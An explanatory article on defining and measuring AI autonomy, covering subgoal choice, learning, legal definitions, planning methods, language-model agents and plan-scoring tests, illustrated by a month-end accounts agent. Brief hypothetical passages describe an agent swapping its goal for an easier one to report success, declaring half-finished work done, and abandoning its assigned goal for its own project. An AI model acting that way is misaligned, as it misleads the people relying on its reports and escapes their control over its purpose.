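# AI autonomy as setting subgoals and adapting behaviour: definitions, measures and workplace readiness

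## What autonomy means and the two-part definition

In artificial intelligence, autonomy is a system's capacity to direct its own behaviour. Engineers, regulators and philosophers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about how much of its behaviour the system must direct and whose direction it replaces. Most current writing uses the word for work that a system does without human intervention. The two-part definition is more demanding. It requires a system to choose its own subgoals in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it, and to change its own behaviour, either by learning or by rewriting the programs that produce that behaviour. Software can run unattended for years without either capacity, so a buyer can't tell from the word "autonomous" on a product page whether the product has them.

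### Basic terms and a worked example

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools or a body, over several steps, in pursuit of a goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, long the field's standard textbook, depict an agent as a loop in which it receives percepts through sensors, acts through effectors, and is judged by a performance measure. In many of today's agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and ordinary software around it, which developers call a scaffold, supplies its tools, memory, prompts and the loop in which it acts. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give LangChain and Auto-GPT as examples of scaffolds.

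An agent's top-level goal is the one a designer or user gives it. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the agent pursues because it serves the top-level goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the service would be useless if the passenger also had to specify every action needed to get there. Some of those actions, such as swerving to avoid a collision, leave no time to consult anyone. People therefore set the goal and some constraints, and the system works out how to achieve it.

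Automation is a broader idea than autonomy. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) applies the word to any process or system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions, which would include a washing machine.

Suppose a company asks software to close its monthly accounts. The software has to match each payment on the bank statement to an invoice, post the entries, reconcile the ledger with the bank balance, and issue the figures by the fourth working day. This is a realistic job for agents, since DCO's *The Emergence of Agentic AI* advises companies to try them, under clear spending limits, in high-volume workflows such as invoice matching. In March two things go wrong. A €4,200 payment to a supplier has no invoice, and the bank has moved the dates and amounts to different columns in its export file. Three programs might be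 doing the work.

| Program | Missing invoice | Changed bank file | The same troubles in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Lists the payment as an exception if the programmer foresaw the case; otherwise stops | The import fails, or wrong figures go through | Same result as in March |
| Agent that replans | Adopts the subgoal of getting the invoice: searches the mailbox, writes to the supplier, books an estimate meanwhile | Inspects the file, works out which column holds what, carries on | Works it all out again, at the same cost |
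| Agent that replans and learns | As the replanning agent | As the replanning agent | Reads the new format from a stored rule; writes to the late supplier a week before month end |

The table doesn't show how closely people supervise each system. The script may have gone unchecked since 2019, while the finance director may insist on approving every email the learning agent drafts.

Comparing such programs requires an operational definition, which states what to observe or do in order to measure the thing defined. To measure learning in this example, an auditor could give the agent a second file in the new format, with no engineer touching the system in between, and compare its time and errors with those of the first attempt. The description "the system learns from experience" does not specify such a test.

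### Three meanings of the word

Autonomy most commonly means independence from human intervention, regardless of who chose the system's steps. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto (February 2026), uses the word this way. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper reserves "autonomy" for the capacity to act without direct human involvement and puts independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation under a separate heading, agency. A thermostat or a basic driverless car can therefore operate independently and still lack the capacity to reason about goals. BSI (2024), the British standards body, similarly defines autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) places full autonomy at the far end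 of such a scale, where people have ceded all control.

An advantage of independence is that evaluators can measure it by counting approvals, corrections and takeovers. But the count depends on what people permit as well as on what the system can do. If the learning agent moved to a company that requires a signature for every outgoing message, it would become less independent even though its software hadn't changed.

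Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019), in *Machine Autonomy*, raise a different objection. If autonomy only requires the absence of ongoing intervention, then a robot counts as autonomous even when its designers have preloaded everything it will ever need. They would ask instead whether a system can learn to cope in an unfamiliar domain, given suitable sensors and actuators but no change to its algorithm. Few systems pass that test, and a company using software for its accounts may not need it to learn unrelated tasks. Their objection to the preloaded robot still holds under a less demanding test, because the fixed script is also preloaded and, in a quiet month, needs no more help than the learning agent does.

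Russell and Norvig's criterion concerns an agent's independence from its designer rather than its user. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County describe a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing AI agents and observed that many authors in this literature still rely on Russell and Norvig's criterion.

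By this standard, the script has almost no autonomy, because its programmer decided in advance how it would respond to every input. The learning agent has a good deal of autonomy. The replanning agent is harder to place. Its percepts guide it, since it reads the changed file and acts on what it finds, but its skill at reading unfamiliar files came from training that its developers chose and finished before the company bought it. The 1995 textbook doesn't settle whether such training counts as the agent's experience or its designers' knowledge, and there was little reason to settle this at the time.

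According to Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Margaret Boden emphasises learning within an agent's own lifetime, which offers a way to narrow the definition. Agents that start out identical come to respond differently to the same situation because they have had different histories. Two copies of the accounts agent, installed at different companies, would show this kind of autonomy if after a year they handled the same late invoice differently, each in a way that suited the suppliers it had dealt with. Two copies of the replanning agent would not show it, because they would still respond to the same situation in the same way.

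A stricter tradition ties autonomy to setting goals. In *Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) used the formal specification language Z to define a three-tier hierarchy. Objects are the bottom tier, agents are objects with goals, and autonomous agents are agents with motivations. *Autonomy*, a later paper on the same framework, explains a motivation as a higher-order source of action that does not derive from anything further. It treats the ability to generate goals from motivations as absolute, unlike the adjustable degrees of autonomy that concern designers in practice. None of the three accounting programs reaches the top tier, because the goal of getting the invoice derives from the goal of closing the accounts, which came from the company.

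The ISO/IEC vocabulary also uses the stronger sense of autonomy. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to change its own goal, or the domain it was meant for, "without external intervention, control or oversight". Gipiškis and colleagues cite this wording as an example of autonomy understood as the absence of oversight. The closing words fit that reading, but the definition also requires the system to be able to change its goal or domain of use. An accounts program that merely runs alone is, in the standard's terms, automated. It would be autonomous if it could, for example, switch to auditing travel expenses without being told to. This definition fits a little awkwardly with the standard's definition of an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An autonomous AI system would then start from objectives people have defined and be able to replace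 them with its own.

### Means, goals and the two-part definition

In the mid-1990s the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a distinction that resolves much of this disagreement. An agent with executive autonomy chooses how to pursue a goal it has been given, while an agent with goal autonomy has its own goals and adopts someone else's only when doing so serves its own. The replanning agent has executive autonomy because it decided to write to the supplier, but it did not consider whether closing the accounts served any goal of its own.

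The distinction between means and goals is less sharp than it looks, because every subgoal is a means to the goal above it and a goal for the steps below it. Getting the invoice, for example, is a means to closing the accounts, but it is also the goal of searching the mailbox. We can still tell them apart by identifying which goal came from outside the agent. If the company had asked for the missing invoice itself, the same search would have been one step below the assigned goal instead of two, and the agent would have chosen less.

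The two-part definition requires a system to find and adopt its own subgoals in pursuit of a top-level goal, but not to set the top-level goal itself. It also takes from Russell and Norvig the requirement that experience, and not only the designer's foresight, should shape behaviour. It extends this requirement to self-programming, in which a system writes or modifies the programs that produce its own behaviour. The learning agent would be doing that if it replaced its import routine with one it had written for the new bank file.

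Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who works on the design of trustworthy systems, has stated something close to it. For Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, autonomy is an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to variations in its environment. He divides this into five functions:

- perception, which interprets the incoming signals;
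- reflection, which builds and updates a model of the environment;
- goal management, which chooses the most appropriate of the possible goals for the present situation;
- planning, which works out how to achieve the chosen goals;
- self-adaptation, which adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change the goal management and planning processes themselves.

Goal management and self-adaptation correspond to the two parts of the definition. Sifakis's chess-playing robot manages goals by choosing strategies according to the position on the board, and each strategy corresponds to a subgoal in a structured hierarchy. The thermostat in his example has neither capability. It switches on and off at fixed temperatures in surroundings it can observe completely, and he classes it as automated, not autonomous. PPC Land's account of the OECD paper, by contrast, describes a thermostat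 as operating independently.

His threshold is lower, though, because an agent counts as autonomous if it uses at least one of the five functions. A camera that only interprets ambiguous images would seem to qualify on perception alone. He also includes independence in the definition, which the two-part version leaves out. In his agents, goal management selects from a list of goals set at design time. Choosing from a list is less demanding than forming a goal that isn't on it, so a definition that refers to a system's "own" subgoals should specify which it requires.

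Ezenkwu and Starkey rank similar attributes. Learning is one of five that any autonomous system must have, along with perception, actuation, awareness of context and decision-making. A higher group includes self-identification of goals and self-recovery, which in their scheme covers self-programming. They want self-recovery because a robot sent somewhere too dangerous for people is of little use if a technician has to go in to reprogram it. By self-identified goals they mean more than subgoals, since the agent should develop the skills to reach a goal that nobody has explicitly defined. They judged in 2019 that this was still a huge challenge in complex real-world tasks. Under their scheme, the replanning agent would not count as autonomous because it doesn't learn, however well it handled the invoice.

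That verdict seems too harsh. The two-part definition is awkward because a system can have one capacity without the other. The replanning agent regularly chooses subgoals but carries nothing over to April. A spam filter that updates itself on every message its owner deletes is constantly adapting, though it never chooses a subgoal. A single yes or no to "is it autonomous?" doesn't show which capacity is missing, and the problems that follow depend on which one it is. The agent that cannot learn keeps costing the same, while the filter that cannot plan fails when the task needs a new step. Treating the definition as two separate questions, each with an answer that comes in degrees, is more informative.

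### Who sets the top-level goal

Most authors who want machines to choose their own subgoals still leave the top-level goal to a designer or user. The simplest reason is that people build artefacts to serve a purpose, and designers set the top-level goal to make sure they do. Some compare this with evolution, which gave living things drives to survive and reproduce that they did not choose. Governments also assume that a person sets the top-level goal. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir quote, describes agents as planning and acting over multiple steps towards a goal that the user has defined. OECD's *What is AI?* holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who began its development, even though some systems develop implicit sub-objectives.

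A fixed goal also gives the employer a standard for checking the accounts agent's work. If the agent could swap its goal for an easier one, it could report success every month. Russell and Norvig warn against asking an agent how well it thinks it has done, since some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig finds this usage "oddly weak". In *Fully autonomous AI*, he points out that philosophers have generally used "autonomy" in Kant's sense of giving oneself the law, which matches the word's Greek roots (*auto*, by oneself, and *nomos*, law). An autonomous agent in that sense decides for itself what to pursue, such as knowledge or justice. An agent with a fixed purpose does not qualify, however cleverly it pursues that purpose.

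Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence that develops an understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal, as people do. He claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such an agent today. Writers on the long-term risks of AI, among them Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, have mostly held that an artificial agent cannot rationally change its final goal, because doing so would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values.

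Even if Totschnig is right about the history of the word, we can keep the two-part definition. Wheeler separates a demanding autonomy, which would require an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience, from a milder kind that systems have when people give them significant control within some domain. Weapons, vehicles and medical assistants already have the milder kind, so we need terms for it whether or not the demanding kind is achievable. Boden's analysis, on which Wheeler builds, also makes autonomy a matter of degree along three axes: how far an agent's own history has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms are self-generated, and how far the agent can reflect on them and modify them. A system can move far along these axes through learning and self-programming before the question of a life-plan arises. Wheeler thinks the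 axes fall short of full autonomy, which is also Totschnig's point.

The two-part definition therefore describes something less than self-government, and its users should say so. That limited autonomy suits bookkeeping software, which nobody wants to choose its own ultimate goals. But the definition doesn't distinguish a system that serves the goal it was given from one that has abandoned it. An agent that quietly dropped the accounts for a project of its own, and chose excellent subgoals for it, would have become more autonomous in Totschnig's sense and in the ISO/IEC sense, but the two-part definition would not reflect the change.

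### Autonomy and adaptiveness in law

Legislators have treated autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties, whereas the two-part definition combines them. Under the OECD's definition of an AI system, which its member countries revised in 2023, systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The revision added adaptiveness and removed the earlier requirement that a system's objectives be "human-defined". The definition in the European Union's AI Act is close to the OECD's but differs in emphasis, since an AI system operates with varying levels of autonomy and *may* exhibit adaptiveness after deployment. A recital to the Act describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because adaptiveness is optional in the EU definition, a model that never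 changes after its release can still be an AI system, and the replanning agent would be one.

Neither text makes the choice of subgoals part of autonomy. The OECD's explanation also does not fully separate autonomy from learning, since it describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement". PPC Land reports that in the OECD's 2026 survey of definitions of AI agents, autonomy was among the features most definitions share, while adaptiveness appeared often but not in all of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and criticises them for treating autonomy as a scalar, a single quantity that a system has more or less of. The criticism applies here, because a single scale cannot sensibly rank the learning agent that needs a signature for every email against the script that needs none.

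Regulators have good reason to treat adaptiveness separately. The OECD notes that if a system keeps learning after release, later changes may invalidate the original assurances about its safety and performance, and any new assurance has to cover every version that future data might produce. An auditor who approves the learning agent in March has approved only its starting point because, unlike the fixed script, it may have changed by December.

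## How AI systems set their own subgoals

To choose a subgoal, an agent needs candidates, an estimate of the resources each would require and how likely it is to work, and a chance to reconsider when circumstances change. Researchers have built several kinds of systems that do this, and they differ mainly in how much of the process the designer specifies beforehand.

### A choice between two routes

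Suppose the accounts agent has until the fourth working day to document the €4,200 payment. It could email the supplier for the invoice, or rebuild the record from the purchase order and the delivery note. A reply usually takes two days, so if the agent waits for a reply and none comes, it has no time left to try the other route. If the route it chose fails, a bookkeeper takes over, which costs €40. A route that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* therefore has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *p*) × €40.

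| | Email the supplier | Rebuild the record |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: cost and chance of success | €2, 80% | €12, 95% |
| Expected cost | 2 + 0.2 × 40 = €10 | 12 + 0.05 × 40 = €14 |
| An hour later: remaining cost and chance of success | €1, 10% | €12, 95% |
| Expected remaining cost | 1 + 0.9 × 40 = €37 | 12 + 0.05 × 40 = €14 |

At the start, the email is the better choice. Pursuing both routes at once would cost €14.40. An hour after sending the email, the agent receives an automatic reply that the supplier's accounts office is closed until the sixth working day. By then the agent has spent €1, which it can't recover on either route, so only the remaining costs count and it should switch. The email would have remained the better choice as long as its chance of success was above 67.5%, the point at which the two expected costs are equal.

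The arithmetic is easy once someone has written down the table. The agent could switch to the purchase order only because it had thought of that option and reconsidered its decision to wait for the supplier.

### Planning by decomposition

The oldest approach stores candidate subgoals as recipes. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains that hierarchical task network (HTN) planning has primitive tasks, which the system can execute directly, and compound tasks, which it must first break down. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a task network as a pair (*T*, *ψ*), where *T* is a finite set of tasks and *ψ* is a set of constraints on them, such as their order. Each recipe, called a method, pairs one compound task with a task network that can replace it.

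The planner receives a library of tasks and methods, a description of the current state, and a compound task to accomplish. It picks a compound task, finds a method whose preconditions hold, replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and repeats until only primitive tasks remain. It then outputs a sequence of executable actions.

In the accounts example, one method might replace "close the month" with four tasks: match the payments, post the entries, reconcile the ledger and issue the figures. Matching is still a compound task, so the planner divides it into one task for each line of the bank statement. For the €4,200 payment, it finds two methods. The first requires an invoice on file, which is missing. The second requires an email address for the supplier and consists of writing to the supplier and booking an estimate. The planner chooses the second, and it appears to an onlooker to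 have set itself the subgoal of getting the invoice.

However, a domain expert supplied that subgoal. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes the resulting tree of tasks as encoding a domain's "standard operating procedures". This appeals to a finance department that already has such procedures and wants software to follow them, but someone has to write them all down. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) says this takes substantial time, and notes that researchers have developed ways to learn HTN libraries from data instead.

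An HTN planner fails when its library has no suitable method. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) points out that the planner searches only for a sequence of actions that accomplishes the task network it was given, rather than any sequence that reaches a goal state. If the missing invoice were in a shared folder that no method mentioned, the planner would not look there, even though it could open the files. It would also fail on the rearranged bank file unless somebody had written a method for working out which column is which. A basic HTN planner would not use the figures in the table either, because it looks for a valid decomposition, not the lowest-cost one.

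### Options and the discovery of subgoals

A reinforcement learning agent learns from experience instead of following preset steps. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn more reward over time. Learning one action at a time is slow when the reward is hundreds of steps away. Hierarchical reinforcement learning therefore lets the agent choose among longer stretches of behaviour, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised as "options" in 1999.

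Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option as a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩:

- *I* is the start condition, which determines the states in which the option may begin.
- *π* is the option's own policy, which selects actions while the option runs.
- *β* is the stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

A robot crossing a building could have an option for reaching the doorway that starts anywhere in the room, steers the robot towards the door, and stops with probability 1 on arrival. A higher-level policy then picks the next option, which can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions. To compare options of different lengths, the robot adds the reward it expects to collect during each option to the value of the state in which the option will end, discounting both by a factor *γ* for every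 step of delay. With *γ* = 0.95 and no reward along the way, an option that takes 20 steps to reach a state worth 30 has a value of 10.8, so it is better than an option that takes 5 steps to reach a state worth 10, which has a value of 7.7.

An engineer can write options by hand, in which case they are much like HTN methods. In option discovery, the agent instead constructs them from data. One approach looks for bottlenecks, which are states that successful routes have in common. If a robot starts in one room and finds its reward only in the next, all its successful trips will pass through the doorway, while many of its failures will not. The program can detect this from records of the trips, without any built-in knowledge of doors. Picking up the key to a locked door can also be a bottleneck. The agent then gives itself an internal reward for reaching the bottleneck, separate from the environment's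 reward, and trains the option's policy to maximise this internal reward.

The designer chose bottlenecks as the kind of subgoal to look for, and the agent's experience determined which states were bottlenecks. Other designers use other criteria, such as making the behaviours that options produce as different as possible, and some now use a language model to suggest what is worth learning.

Discovering a problem's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without a hierarchy, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. The method is worthwhile when the agent will face many tasks in which it can reuse what it found. It also needs some successful trips to compare, so it helps least where the reward is hardest to reach.

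Options also do not extend what an agent could do in principle, since the best policy can always be expressed in single actions. They can even rule out that policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves a robot from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. In the simplest arrangement, the agent reconsiders only when the current option ends, so an option for waiting on a supplier's reply would continue even after the automatic message arrived. Designers can let the agent interrupt an option partway through, but deliberating more often takes more computation.

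### Changing goals when expectations fail

Most research on planning has treated the goal as fixed from the moment the planner receives it, as Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning*, observe. Goal-driven autonomy drops that assumption. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed it as a framework for agents that reason about which goals to pursue, and built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) to demonstrate it. In the accounting example, the process would go like this:

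1. Expectation. Along with the plan, the agent predicts what it should observe after each step. After the import, the entries should add up to the change in the bank balance.
2. Discrepancy. It compares the prediction with what it finds, and the total is €61,000 out.
3. Explanation. It looks for a fact it had not observed that would account for the difference: the bank has moved the columns.
4. New goal. Given that explanation, it forms the goal of identifying the right columns.
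5. Choice among goals. It ranks the new goal against those already pending, and puts it ahead of matching payments because the matches depend on it.

The agent then passes the chosen goal to an ordinary planner, which for ARTUE was an HTN planner. This process differs from simply planning again because the agent first tries to explain what went wrong. An agent that replanned towards its old goal without asking why the total was wrong might import the same file in the same way. Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on scenarios in a Navy training simulation. It performed well, and each component contributed to the result. The same three researchers later found that goal reasoning did better than either planning once or replanning towards the initial goal in scenarios where the agent could not see everything that mattered.

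ARTUE formulated its new goals from rules, so its designers had to foresee what kinds of goal it might need, though not when it would need them. The process also depends on the agent explaining events correctly. If the accounts agent wrongly put the €61,000 down to fraud, it would adopt a goal that makes sense for a problem the company doesn't have, such as freezing all payments. That goal would also not be a subgoal under the two-part definition, since freezing payments does nothing to close the accounts. Nothing in the five steps prevents an agent that can revise its goals from revising the one it was given.

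A system may not need to reason explicitly about goals to behave this way. In one experiment, the planner of a simulated Navy ship modelled what unseen adversaries might do and how the ship's actions could thwart them. The ship began patrolling around the cargo vessels it was protecting, though nobody had programmed patrolling as a goal.

### Goals invented for practice

Some agents set their own goals when no task requires it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of this work, calls agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they generate their own goals and learning signals. The term excludes agents that learn to reach goals supplied from outside.

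An autotelic agent starts with a way of representing goals and a function that measures progress towards any goal it can represent. It picks a goal, attempts it, scores the attempt with that function, adjusts its policy, and picks another. This produces a policy that takes a goal as an input, which gives the agent a stock of skills for later use. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Oudeyer (2022) say that choosing its own goals lets the agent form a curriculum, from easy goals to harder ones, in an environment that offers no reward. They favour goals expressed in language, which are abstract and can be recombined. For example, an agent that has learned to open a cupboard and to carry a lamp can set itself the goal of putting the lamp in the cupboard.

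The designer still determines which goals the agent can represent, but the agent chooses which one to try next. A practice goal counts as a subgoal only if the skill it builds later helps with the agent's assigned work. For example, an accounts agent might spend a quiet week in practice on bank files with scrambled columns, then use that skill on the company's accounts in March. It might equally learn to sort suppliers by the length of their names, which the company would probably never need.

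AI agents that are free to choose their own goals may still choose similar ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that were each asked to create something impressive. Over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own source code. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

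### Plans, task lists and delegation in language-model agents

A language model can propose subgoals that no one listed for it, because its training text contains many descriptions of how people do things. It takes a request in ordinary language, along with any tools, instructions and notes the scaffold provides, and writes a plan or list of tasks.

In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a scaffold for long everyday requests, the model splits the request into an ordered list of subtasks and works on them one at a time, and a final step combines the results. The scaffold keeps the original request in view throughout as the purpose that every subtask must serve. This design is meant to keep the agent from taking on too much at once, drifting from the goal, or losing track of what it has already done.

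A list of subgoals written at the start can go out of date. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that planning everything first works when the environment is predictable enough for the plan to stay valid, and that researchers have moved towards alternating between planning and acting as they take on less predictable tasks. But constant replanning is not always worth the extra computation. In one comparison cited in the survey, on well-defined tasks involving data tools, agents that made a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh at every step, and used between a half and a third of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Breaking a task down more elaborately can also reduce performance if the guidance that reaches a step no longer fits what the step needs.

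Some scaffolds include instructions for when the model should revise a subgoal. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) divides the work between a planner and an actor. It instructs the planner to choose a small subgoal, state the observed facts that make it feasible, and explain how the actor can tell when it is complete. When the actor objects, the planner should change the subgoal if a necessary premise has failed and keep it if the evidence still supports it. In the supplier email example, the necessary premise was that somebody would answer by the fourth working day, and the automatic reply invalidated it.

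Language-model agents also have trouble recognising when a task is complete. An option has a stopping condition, but a language-model agent often has to judge for itself whether it has finished. Chen and colleagues include declaring a half-finished job done among the characteristic failures on long tasks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to one of the strongest current models, still has a section for developers whose agent ends its turn before the work is complete.

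In larger jobs, one agent delegates subtasks to others, often called subagents. The software company Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on a single project. According to Willison's summary in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the company settled on a system in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The scoring guide in *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that direct other agents, penalises poor delegation, including vague assignments such as "check this", helpers with overlapping responsibilities, and lead agents that wait for results and then ignore them.

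Agents that decide where to work can search areas that a designer's assignment leaves out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and coordinated through a shared forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Inside those directories, the two approaches found about the same number of flaws per token, so the group's advantage seems to have come from choosing where to look.

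Mathematics provides an unusually detailed record of agents choosing subgoals. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded once they had a platform that kept a graph of all the statements they still had to prove. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and agents used the graph to decide what to attempt next.

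Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several decisions of the kind in the invoice example. On the ninth day, an agent found an elegant new way to prove a lemma, saw that it depended on a result nobody had yet proved on the platform, and returned to its original plan. On the tenth, an agent replaced a hard statement with an algebraic version that could be proved from results already available. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and so discarded several impossible subgoals.

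The agents' estimates of how long steps would take were much less reliable. One agent estimated "weeks" for a step that took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Another estimated days for a lemma whose proof needed a theorem estimated in the project to take months. Errors this large can lead an agent to take the wrong route even when it compares its routes correctly. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they show that agents made such decisions but not how often the decisions were good.

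### Choosing a subgoal and carrying out a decomposition

A system that works through subgoals hasn't necessarily chosen them. *HDDL* (2019) presents a language for describing hierarchical task network (HTN) problems, in which a compound task is only a name for a pre-defined set of task networks. When two methods for breaking down a task both apply, the planner chooses between them. But someone else wrote both methods and the conditions for using them, so anyone who read the method library beforehand could list every subgoal the planner would ever adopt.

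The difference shows when a candidate subgoal is removed. If the company deletes the method for writing to suppliers, the HTN planner has no plan for the €4,200 payment. A language-model agent whose instructions never mention suppliers may well write to one anyway, or think of the purchase order. The robot that discovers doorways falls between the two, because somebody decided what kind of state was worth finding but didn't name the doorway. Choosing a subgoal also requires that the system could have chosen differently. If an agent emails the supplier regardless of the drawbacks or the chance of success, and carries on after the automatic reply, it is following a procedure, even if it composed that procedure itself.

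Language models don't always set their own subgoals. One that works through a fixed checklist follows its designer's decomposition of the task, just as an HTN planner does. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) criticises companies for giving each team or type of problem its own subagent, which makes the software's structure copy the organisation chart. In several of the deployments it compares, a single agent with a library of skills did better, often at lower cost, because the model no longer needed most of the structure that designers had built for it. The article still recommends subagents for parallel work and for when one agent's context becomes overloaded. Removing a designer's router or planner leaves the model to decide how to divide the task, so a software update can give the system more choice in how it handles the same request.

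Who chooses the subgoals can also differ between levels of a task. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, they found the steps of the proof themselves. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people had assigned different versions of the question to different groups of agents, along with some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity. When the agents solved that one, people moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result to build on. People therefore chose the subgoal of trying an easier problem first, which is a classic strategy.

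Agents can work more independently and yet choose fewer of their own subgoals, as the second team did in the Fermat project, where agents have now proved the theorem twice. In the first run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents found the intermediate statements by following a published version of the human proof. A researcher occasionally told them which part should come first. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. But people had given this team 59 intermediate milestones at the outset, along with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run, and left the lead agent to divide up the rest.

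## Tests of finding and choosing subgoals

An agent's choice of subgoals is hard to score because testers seldom know which subgoals were the best available. The simplest solution is to compare the agent's plan with one an expert wrote. Newer tests either leave the task unstated to see whether the agent finds it, or measure how quickly the agent's choices produce a result, whatever its plan.

### Comparing a plan with a reference

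Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected formulas that other researchers have proposed for judging agents. Several of them compare an agent's plan with a reference plan or a known minimum:

- The granularity score takes the difference between the number of steps in the two plans, divides it by the larger number, and subtracts the result from 1. The proposed pass mark is 0.75.
- The efficiency ratio is the minimum number of necessary actions divided by the number the agent took, with a pass mark of 0.80.
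- Plan adherence goes through the two plans side by side until the shorter one ends, and gives the share of positions at which both have the same action.

Suppose the accounts agent has to document the €4,200 payment. A bookkeeper has written a six-step reference plan without knowing that a colleague saved the invoice in a shared folder. The steps are to search the mailbox, email the supplier, book an estimate, read the reply, enter the invoice and remove the estimate. The table scores four plans, taking these six steps as the minimum.

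| Agent's plan | Steps | Granularity | Efficiency | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open the shared folder, enter the invoice | 2 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Check for a duplicate payment, then follow the reference | 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Email six unrelated suppliers | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two-step shared-folder plan is the best of the four, but its granularity score is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, well below the pass mark. Its adherence is zero because the reference plan starts in the mailbox instead of the folder and enters the invoice at step five instead of step two. Its efficiency ratio is 3, which should be impossible, so six steps was never the true minimum. With the minimum corrected to two, the shared-folder plan would have an efficiency ratio of 1 and the reference plan 0.33, but the tester could make that correction only after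 seeing the agent's plan.

The useless plan gets the maximum score for granularity and efficiency because both formulas count steps regardless of what the steps do. It scores zero for plan adherence, but so does the careful plan that adds one check, because the extra step moves all the others down by one place. Lassiter and Bent describe plan adherence as the probability that a sequence of actions will complete the task, but their formula has no term for completion.

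These scores measure how closely an agent follows the expert's steps. They are useful where the law or a company's rules prescribe those steps, but as measures of subgoal choice they penalise an agent for choosing better subgoals than the expert did.

### Work that nobody assigned

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tests models without giving them a stated task. Its benchmark, PROBE, gives a model about 80 files (emails, calendar entries and documents) belonging to an invented office worker, a description of that person's job and colleagues, and a menu of about 25 actions. The files contain evidence of one problem that matters to the worker, such as a missed deadline. The model has to find the documents that reveal the problem, describe it, choose the one action that resolves it, and fill in details such as who should receive a reminder.

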